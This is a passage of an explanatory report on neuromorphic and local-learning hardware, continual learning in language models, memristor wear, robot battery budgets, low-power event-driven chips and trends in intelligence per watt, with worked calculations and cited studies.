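GPUs have another disadvantage when a small network learns from one example at a time. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, measured several learning methods on a Jetson Orin Nano GPU. The most demanding method did about 100 times as much arithmetic per example as the simplest but took at most 1.7 times as long, because the GPU spent most of its time starting each small calculation.

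### Learning from the timing of spikes

A chip can avoid the backward pass if each synapse changes its weight using only information available on the spot. The best-known rule of this kind is *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP). An input that spikes just before the receiving neuron may have helped to trigger it, so the rule strengthens that connection. An input that spikes just afterwards can't have helped, so the rule weakens it. A common version is

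Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Here Δt is the time from the input's spike to the neuron's, A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible increase and decrease, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose A₊ is 0.010, A₋ is 0.012 and τ is 20 milliseconds. If the input spikes 10 milliseconds before the neuron, the weight rises by 0.0061, and if it spikes 10 milliseconds after, the weight falls by 0.0073. If the input spikes 60 milliseconds before the neuron, the weight rises by only 0.0005.

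STDP picks up patterns in the input whether or not they are useful. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) explains that learning towards a goal needs a *three-factor rule*, which adds a reward or error signal to the activity of the two neurons. The synapse doesn't change its weight immediately. It stores the change that STDP proposes in a fading record called an eligibility trace, E, and applies it when the third signal, M, arrives:

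Δw = M · E

If the trace starts at 0.0061 and fades with a time constant of two seconds, 0.0037 is left after one second. A reward of M = 1 at that moment raises the weight by 0.0037, a penalty of M = −1 lowers it by the same amount, and M = 0 leaves it unchanged. The trace therefore connects an action with a later result.

Chung and Kozma used a more informative signal, the difference between what the agent expected and what happened:

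δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward the agent expected before acting, r is the reward it received, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ is a discount for later rewards. If the agent expected 5 points, received 1 and now expects 6 more, then with γ = 1 the result is 2 points better than expected. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied this rule to standard control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simple simulated spacecraft.

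These tasks are tiny compared with an agent's work, probably because the third signal is usually the same for every synapse. If a thousand synapses were active before a reward, the rule strengthens all of them, including any that made the result worse. The rule needs many repetitions to separate the helpful synapses from the rest, whereas backpropagation calculates a separate correction for each weight.

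### What a chip has learned by itself

Intel's first Loihi chip has a programmable learning engine in each of its 128 neuromorphic cores, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). Researchers have used it to learn odours, objects and gestures. Loihi 2 has learning engines too, and SpiNNaker2 can run local learning rules in software.

Hajizada and colleagues taught the Loihi 2 chip to recognise 40 classes of object from video. A fixed, pretrained network turned each frame into 1,280 numbers. The chip compared these with stored examples, called prototypes, and the neuron with the closest prototype spiked first. When no prototype was close enough, or the answer was wrong, an unused neuron stored the new input.

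They also designed a three-factor rule for adjusting existing prototypes:

Δw = α (r · x − |r| · w · y)

Here x is the input to one synapse, w is its weight, y is how well the whole prototype matches the input, and α is the learning rate. The value of r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The last term stops the weights from growing without limit. With w = 0.6, x = 0.8, y = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a correct answer, the weight rises by 0.026.

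The accuracies below were measured after 25 videos of each object. "Replay" stores old examples and trains on them again. SLDA is a statistical method that also tracks how the 1,280 numbers vary together.

| Method and processor | Accuracy | Time per example | Energy per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Prototypes, Jetson CPU | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
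| Prototypes, Jetson GPU | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| Replay, Jetson GPU | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA, Jetson GPU | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

Loihi 2 needed 183 times less energy than the Jetson's GPU and 70 times less than the Jetson's CPU when running nearly the same algorithm. This is strong evidence that local learning hardware can greatly reduce the energy needed for small, frequent updates.

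The saving for a complete system would be far smaller, because these figures leave out the network that processes the video. On the Jetson, an efficient 8-bit version of that network uses 6.7 millijoules per frame, not counting idle power, and learning the prototypes adds 1.15 millijoules. Moving only the learning to Loihi 2 would therefore save about 15% of the total.

The chip also ran a simplified version that stored each prototype once and never adjusted it, which is closer to saving an example than to improving a skill. Its 384,000 adjustable weights were all in the last layer. Llama 3 8B has about 20,000 times as many weights.

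### Forgetting happens on any chip

A network that learns something new often loses skills it already had. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and it happens because the network stores different skills in the same weights.

Suppose a network computes y = w₁a + w₂b. Its first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and it learns the weights 1 and 1. Its second task is to output 3 when a is 1 and b is 0. Training on the second task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because b is 0. The network now outputs 4 on the first task. The weights 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training can find them if the developer mixes in examples of the first task.

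The same calculation would produce the same forgetting on a GPU, a memristor array or Loihi 2. Hajizada and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from a network's best accuracy on each object to its final accuracy. Accuracy fell by 65 percentage points with ordinary training, 11 with the conventional form of the prototype method and 13 with its spiking form, so the improvement came from the algorithm.

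Sutton also treats forgetting as a problem of method, calling it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. Oak Lab's first research is on another algorithm, which gives credit only to signals that help predict something, whereas standard training spreads the blame for each error over all the weights.

### Language models that go on learning on GPUs

Researchers have reduced forgetting in language models without new hardware. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The teacher gets a question along with an expert's answer, while the student gets only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its choice of each word closer to the teacher's.

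Seeing the expert's answer makes the model a much better teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% after seeing a suitable demonstration. The teacher also behaved more like the original model than a model trained to copy the experts directly did, so learning from it meant overwriting less old behaviour. In the main experiment, one model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in that order. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with direct copying each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

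Three skills are a short sequence, and the method needs expert demonstrations, which an agent working alone usually lacks. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested a related method that learns from feedback and found it "powerful yet fragile".

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in context with learning in the weights. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software project or querying one database. The agent learned only from its own attempts, and the researchers scored it on each task before it learned from that task. They updated the weights in two ways. In GRPO, the agent made 16 attempts, and the update made the choices in those that scored above average more likely. SDPO showed the model a successful attempt or the feedback, then used it as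 its own teacher. Both methods trained a LoRA adapter.

| | Fixed weights | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past attempts in context | 28.8% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Successful past attempts in context | 49.4% | 48.2% | 51.6% |

Keeping successful attempts in the context raised the success rate by about 21 points, while the better weight update raised it by 8. Combining them added only 2 points over context alone. Agents with past attempts in context repeated fewer lookups of information they already had, but they also increasingly submitted database answers without running a query to test them. Updating the weights with GRPO restored much of this testing.

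Each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks, so the agent was unlikely to run out of context, and weight updates might matter more over a year. The researchers didn't measure whether the model became worse at unrelated work. Still, the experiment shows that a GPU-based agent can learn from its own experience both through its context and through weight updates.

Google has tried changing the network itself. In its HOPE model, presented in November 2025, some weights change quickly and others slowly. *Transformer* reports that HOPE outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it has at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks such designs probably just make a model "forget a little bit less".

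### Memristors wear out

Memristors look attractive for learning because voltage pulses can adjust a weight in place. Their drift can also help. *Analog Alchemy* (2024) describes phase-change devices whose drift serves as a fading eligibility trace, which takes up less than a tenth of the chip area that earlier circuits needed.

However, writing to a memristor physically rearranges its material, and the device fails after enough writes. Endurance differs greatly between types of device. If the chip changes a memristor ten times a second, one that survives a million writes lasts about 28 hours, and one that survives a billion lasts about three years. Inference mostly avoids the problem, because the chip only reads the weights.

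Learning also requires finer steps than many devices can store. A memristor with 16 levels between 0 and 1 has gaps of about 0.067, so it would take eleven STDP changes of 0.0061 to move it up one level. The chip can instead keep a running total of the small changes in digital memory and write to the memristor only when the total is large enough. At one write an hour, a device that survives a million writes would last 114 years. But the chip then needs a second memory for every weight being trained, which reduces the saving in space and energy.

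Olin-Ammentorp writes that researchers have achieved high endurance, stable storage, many levels and large arrays in resistive memory, but that combining them in one commercial-scale system remains difficult.

### Learning at once or overnight

An agent that can wait until night to update its weights doesn't need any of this hardware. Suppose Llama 3 8B trains once on the 2.3 million new tokens from one day of Hausfather's agent use. That takes about 1.1×10¹⁷ operations, or less than five minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its peak. Including cooling and other equipment, the training uses 0.14 kilowatt-hours, while Hausfather's agents used 3 in a day. Mixing in an equal amount of old text to prevent forgetting would double the time and energy. A model that used a trillion weights for every token would need about ten hours on one H100 and 17 kilowatt-hours to train on the new tokens alone.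 That would be expensive for one person's assistant but affordable for an agent doing a skilled job. Reinforcement learning would take more computation, because the agent has to make many attempts at each task.

During the day, the context and notes would hold what the agent had just learned. The brain seems to do something similar, with the hippocampus storing new memories quickly and the neocortex absorbing them more slowly, partly during sleep.

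New hardware would most help an agent that must change its weights within seconds, from a single stream of experience and on little power. Sutton's goal of 20 watts is an extreme case. Reading a trillion 8-bit weights from an H100's memory takes about 93 joules, so 20 watts would allow one complete reading about every five seconds, with no power left for arithmetic or for updating the weights. Such an agent would need memory much closer to its processors, or an algorithm that reads and changes only a small fraction of the weights at each step, and local learning chips are designed for both.

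Even if a chip cut the energy needed for each weight update a thousandfold, the agent would still need a way to decide what to learn, and it could learn the wrong things a thousand times more often. Liu says that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve and add the new knowledge without overwriting the old. Nobody has demonstrated this on any hardware.

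## Power budgets for robots and small devices

A humanoid robot runs its motors and its computer from the same battery. A more efficient chip reduces only the computer's power use, so the running time it adds depends on how large a share of the total that was.

### How much of the battery goes to the computer

Motors use most of a robot's energy, and computing ranks second with a meaningful share, according to *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of studies from 2020 to 2024. For example, the motors of the small research humanoid in *ToddlerBot* (2025) use an estimated 60 watts while it walks. Its computer and camera use about 15 watts, which is about 20% of the total.

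The makers of two larger humanoids publish battery capacities and running times but don't list the computer's power use separately. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* lists 2.3 kilowatt-hours and five hours of running time for the Figure 03 robot, an average of 460 watts. 1X lists 842 watt-hours and four hours for its NEO robot, an average of about 210 watts. NEO uses a version of Jetson Thor, a robot computer that NVIDIA put on general sale in August 2025 (Crowe, 2025, *NVIDIA Jetson Thor bring 2K teraflops of AI compute to robots*). Wccftech's *NVIDIA makes first major move in physical AI with Jetson Thor* gives the computer's power range as 40 to 130 watts.

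If the computer's share of the power is c, a chip that does the same work on a tenth of the energy multiplies the running time by

1 / (1 − 0.9c)

The table applies this to all three robots. Figure 03 has its own pair of low-power GPUs, so its rows assume a computer in Jetson Thor's range.

| Robot | Computer power | Share of total | Running time | With a tenfold better chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
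| ToddlerBot, walking | 15 W (with camera) | 20% | 1 h | 1 h 13 min |
| NEO | 40 W | 19% | 4 h | 4 h 50 min |
| NEO | 130 W | 62% | 4 h | 9 h |
| Figure 03 | 40 W | 9% | 5 h | 5 h 25 min |
| Figure 03 | 130 W | 28% | 5 h | 6 h 42 min |

The nine-hour figure is probably unrealistic, because a computer drawing a constant 130 watts would leave NEO only 80 watts for its 75 joints and everything else. A gain of around 20% is more plausible for a robot that moves most of the time.

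Better motors could add more running time. *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) simulated people and a humanoid making the same movements, and found the human muscles 3.3 times as efficient on average as the robot's motors. If ToddlerBot's motors improved by that factor, it would walk for two and a quarter hours on the same charge. The simulations ignored contact forces, such as those between the feet and the ground, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

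The computer uses a much larger share of the power in a robot that mostly stands still. ToddlerBot's battery lasts three to five hours in ordinary research use, when the robot walks only occasionally. The larger of its two batteries holds about 74 watt-hours, so with that battery the robot draws an average of 15 to 25 watts. The computer and camera account for at least 60% of this. An efficient chip therefore helps most when an always-on agent is waiting and watching.

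### Charging quickly instead

A robot with a short battery life can work nearly around the clock if it can swap its batteries quickly. Current humanoids run for between 90 minutes and five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026), though the Chinese company UBTech has since announced one that lasts eight hours (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026). Shaik's *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* (2026) reports that Samsung is expected to show a humanoid that swaps its own two battery packs in 10 minutes.

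Agility Robotics plans for its Digit 5 robot to work 90 minutes on each nine-minute charge. *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a target of more than 20 working hours a day and customer trials due in the first half of 2027. The previous model worked two minutes for each minute of charging, which allowed 16 hours of work a day.

On Digit 5's schedule, a chip that extended each charge by 20% would increase the robot's running time between charges from 90 minutes to 108, but its working day only from 21.8 hours to 22.2. The maker might do better to keep the running time at 90 minutes and fit a smaller, lighter battery.

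### Using the savings for a larger model

A maker could also use the gain to run a more capable model. Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 273 gigabytes per second, about a twelfth of an H100's speed. With 4-bit weights, the 27-billion-weight model that Luo and colleagues used for their coding agent takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so Jetson Thor could run it at up to 20 tokens per second. A robot can therefore already carry a model that does useful work as an agent. A trillion-weight model would need 500 gigabytes at the same precision, which is more memory than Jetson Thor has.

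If Figure 03 carried an extra computer that drew a kilowatt, roughly what a busy agent on a leading model uses in a data centre, its running time would fall from five hours to about an hour and 35 minutes. With an extra computer ten times as efficient, it would run for just over four hours. A tenfold gain in efficiency matters far more here than it does for today's on-board computers, because it could determine whether a robot can carry such an agent at all. The robot would still need enough memory to hold the model.

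### Which decisions can wait for a data centre

Whether a robot can leave its largest model in a data centre depends on how soon it needs each answer.

A humanoid robot can't rely on a distant data centre to keep its balance. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes software that rebalances a humanoid hundreds of times a second. At 200 corrections a second, each has to be ready within five milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 500 kilometres away takes about five milliseconds, which leaves no time for computation. Radio links and network equipment add further delays, which vary.

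Arm movements allow more time, because the models that produce them plan a short sequence of movements at a time. A plan of 50 small movements lasts one second if the robot makes 50 a second. A remote model that takes 0.3 seconds to reply can still deliver the next plan in time if the robot requests it at least 0.3 seconds before the current one ends. But the new plan will rely on a camera image that is 0.3 seconds old, which is acceptable for folding a towel but too old for catching a falling glass. According to Humanoid.Guide, the robot maker Figure avoids the problem by running its movement model, Helix, entirely on the robot.

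A planner that decides which room to tidy next can take several seconds. NEO walks at 1.4 metres per second, so it would cover 28 centimetres during the 0.2-second wait typical of the lightly loaded Vera Rubin rack, and almost 13 metres during the nine-second waits that occurred under heavy load. The longer delay is acceptable only if something on board can stop the robot when a person steps in front of it.

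| Decision | Tolerable delay (rough estimate) | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping balance | A few milliseconds | On board |
| Stopping for a person | Under 0.1 seconds | On board |
| Planning the next arm movement | A few tenths of a second | On board, or nearby with a reliable link |
| Choosing the next step of a job | Seconds | Either |
| Learning from the day's work | Hours | Data centre |

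The connection's capacity also limits how much computing a robot can offload. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that human senses can produce about 2 gigabytes of information per second. A robot with comparable sensors would need a 16-gigabit-per-second connection to send everything it recorded, so it has to discard most of the data on board. Even a robot with a remote planner therefore needs a fairly capable computer of its own.

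### Speck and the milliwatt range

Event-driven chips already suit the much smaller job of detecting that something has happened. Speck, a chip from SynSense, combines a 128 by 128 pixel event camera with nine spiking cores on a piece of silicon about 6 by 5 millimetres. It has no clock. Each circuit starts work when data arrives from the one before it, so almost nothing switches when the scene is still. Yao, Richter and colleagues measured the processor's resting power at 0.42 milliwatts (*Spike-based dynamic computing with asynchronous sensing-computing neuromorphic chip*, 2024).

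They also found that spiking networks save less power than one might expect when there is visual input, because the networks fire about as much for unimportant input as for important input. They added a small component to the network that scores each short stretch of input and drops the less useful half. This saved power and made the network more accurate.

| Task | Power, all input | Power, half the input | Accuracy, all input | Accuracy, half the input |
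|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | 9.5 mW | 3.8 mW | 81% | 90% |
| Walking style, by day | 16.1 mW | 7.3 mW | 86% | 90% |
| Walking style, by night | 46.8 mW | 12.3 mW | 86% | 91% |

Xu and colleagues, in their work on spike-driven language models, put Speck's power use in typical vision tasks at 0.7 to 15 milliwatts. That range fits the figures for the improved networks, though 0.7 milliwatts was the lowest reading for a single recording. None of these figures includes the camera. A 0.6 watt-hour coin cell could power the processor alone for 60 days at rest, or for nearly a week of continuous gesture recognition.

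An NVIDIA RTX 3090 drew 30,079 milliwatts on the gesture task, almost 8,000 times as much as Speck, but the card draws 30,000 milliwatts when idle. Subtracting both machines' resting power leaves 79 milliwatts for the card and 3.4 for Speck, a ratio of 23. The larger ratio is still valid for a device that must always be on, because it draws resting power continuously. But a small device such as a doorbell wouldn't use a desktop gaming card, so a low-power microcontroller would have been a more useful comparison.

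Speck's network is tiny, with three main layers, and Yao and colleagues accept limited precision and flexibility in return for low power. The energy Speck saves by letting a larger processor sleep depends on how often false alarms wake that processor. If the watching chip uses 10 milliwatts, it needs 864 joules a day. If each false alarm wakes a 2-watt processor for ten seconds, the processor uses 20 joules each time, so 43 false alarms a day would double the device's energy use. With a false alarm every minute, the device would use 34 times as much energy as the watching chip alone, but about a sixth of what the 2-watt processor would use if it ran all day.

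### A "motor-control" chip tested on heartbeats

In August 2026, Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* described a device that needed 10,000 times fewer calculations than conventional AI. The device imitates part of the cerebellum, the brain region that coordinates movement, but the researchers tested it on recordings of heartbeats, not on controlling motors.

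The device is a *memtransistor*, a component that combines memory and a transistor. Its response to repeated pulses gradually grows when the voltage is in one direction, but starts strong and fades when the voltage is reversed. Northwestern University's *AI gets a cerebellum* (2026) explains that circuits in the cerebellum use two opposing signals in a similar way. The signals stay in balance during routine events, and a surprise briefly upsets that balance.

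In *Cerebellum-Inspired Memtransistors Enable Emergent Differentiation for Hardware-Efficient Novelty Detection* (2026), Sangwan, Raman and colleagues measured individual memtransistors and used the results to simulate a network of them. The network detected irregular heartbeats within a fifth of a beat, with more than 98% accuracy. The factor of 10,000 compares its number of operations with that of a standard transformer on the same data. The paper's summary describes the baseline more broadly, as existing silicon-based approaches.

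Counting operations doesn't measure energy, and a transformer does far more computation than this task requires. Some ordinary digital heartbeat classifiers need less than 4 kilobytes of memory and are about 97% accurate. The result from Mark Hersam's team is better evidence for a clever way of detecting novelty than for a 10,000-fold energy saving. Hersam, who co-led the work, told Live Science that real performance would depend on the devices' speed and size, and that the team hasn't yet scaled them to the level of commercial silicon.

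A robot could use a fast signal that something unexpected has happened, such as a person stepping into its path. But the device can't yet learn that a repeated event has become normal, so a robot beside a conveyor belt might treat every passing box as unexpected. The team plans to work on this next.

### Hearing aids before data centres

Martin Trefzer, who researches bio-inspired systems at the University of York, told British MPs in June 2026 that neuromorphic hardware can show its value in the short term only through specific applications. He gave the example of a hearing aid (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Current hearing aids use digital chips and pre-trained models. Trefzer imagines a sensor that responds to sound directly and does some of the processing itself, potentially using orders of magnitude less energy. The device could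 also adapt to its wearer's surroundings. He doesn't expect neuromorphic data centres to take over running today's language models soon.

Trefzer uses "short term" to mean two to five years, the time he said a viable prototype would need, so products may take longer. His reasoning is persuasive because a hearing aid has the features that favour event-driven chips, including a single user, one stream of input and a tiny battery.

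Ordinary chips are competing with neuromorphic chips for the same devices. Eiman Kanjo, a professor at Nottingham Trent University, told the committee that her students already run language models on wearables without a cloud connection. She also described a wearable camera that counts the people in view and then discards the images, which protects their privacy. Her field, TinyML, involves shrinking models to fit on small devices such as microcontrollers. Neuromorphic hearing aids will have to beat those devices, which are already cheap and keep improving.

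### Will ordinary chips get there first?

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly models on local machines are improving. They define intelligence per watt as a model's accuracy divided by the average power it draws while answering. They ran more than 20 models on about a million single questions, from everyday chat to graduate-level science. For chat, a local model succeeded if a judging model rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. Most other questions had known answers.

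| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Quadro RTX 6000 | RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Questions answered successfully | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models raised accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. Better chips contributed a factor of 1.7, which corresponds to a fall in average power (accuracy divided by accuracy per watt) from about 290 watts to 170.

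For a battery, energy per answer matters more than power, and by that measure the gain was 18-fold. Models again contributed a factor of 3.1, but chips contributed a factor of 5.9 because the newer chip also finished each answer sooner. Whether models or chips contributed more therefore depends on the measure.

The 2025 "local" system draws 170 watts, more than Jetson Thor's maximum and 80% of what the whole NEO robot uses. The 71.3% figure applies only to single questions, which are easier than an agent's work. If an agent needed ten correct steps in a row and had a 71.3% chance at each, it would finish only about 3% of its jobs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that their main patterns also hold on two agent benchmarks.

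The two-year trend can't continue in the same form. Accuracy on these questions can rise by at most another factor of 1.4, to 100%. The hardware gain also looks faster than it was, since the Quadro RTX 6000's data sheet dates from 2019 and the M4 Max from 2024. A 5.9-fold gain over those five and a half years is a little under 40% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for data-centre chips. At that pace, ordinary chips would take about seven years to match a competing chip that is ten times as efficient today.

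If a neuromorphic chip had a tenfold lead, ordinary chips would need seven years to catch up, which would be enough time to bring it to market. But Loihi 2's measured advantage over a small GPU in generating text was less than twofold, and ordinary chips would close that gap in under two years.

Better models also reduce the need for a new kind of chip. If a model with a tenth of the weights gives equally good answers, a robot can run it on roughly a tenth of the energy with the computer it already has. A neuromorphic chip could also benefit from the smaller model, but there would be less energy left to save, and the motors would use a larger share of the battery's energy.

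Robots with a good connection can also send some of their work to a data centre. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million questions, sending each either to a small model on a local machine or to a large one in a data centre. Software that chose correctly 80% of the time, and fell back to the large model when it was wrong, used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model. Nearly all of the saving came from using smaller models, since the data-centre chips were more efficient at running the same model. A robot's choice would also depend on its battery and the deadline. It could send an easy question to the data centre if the battery was low, but would have to handle an urgent one on board.
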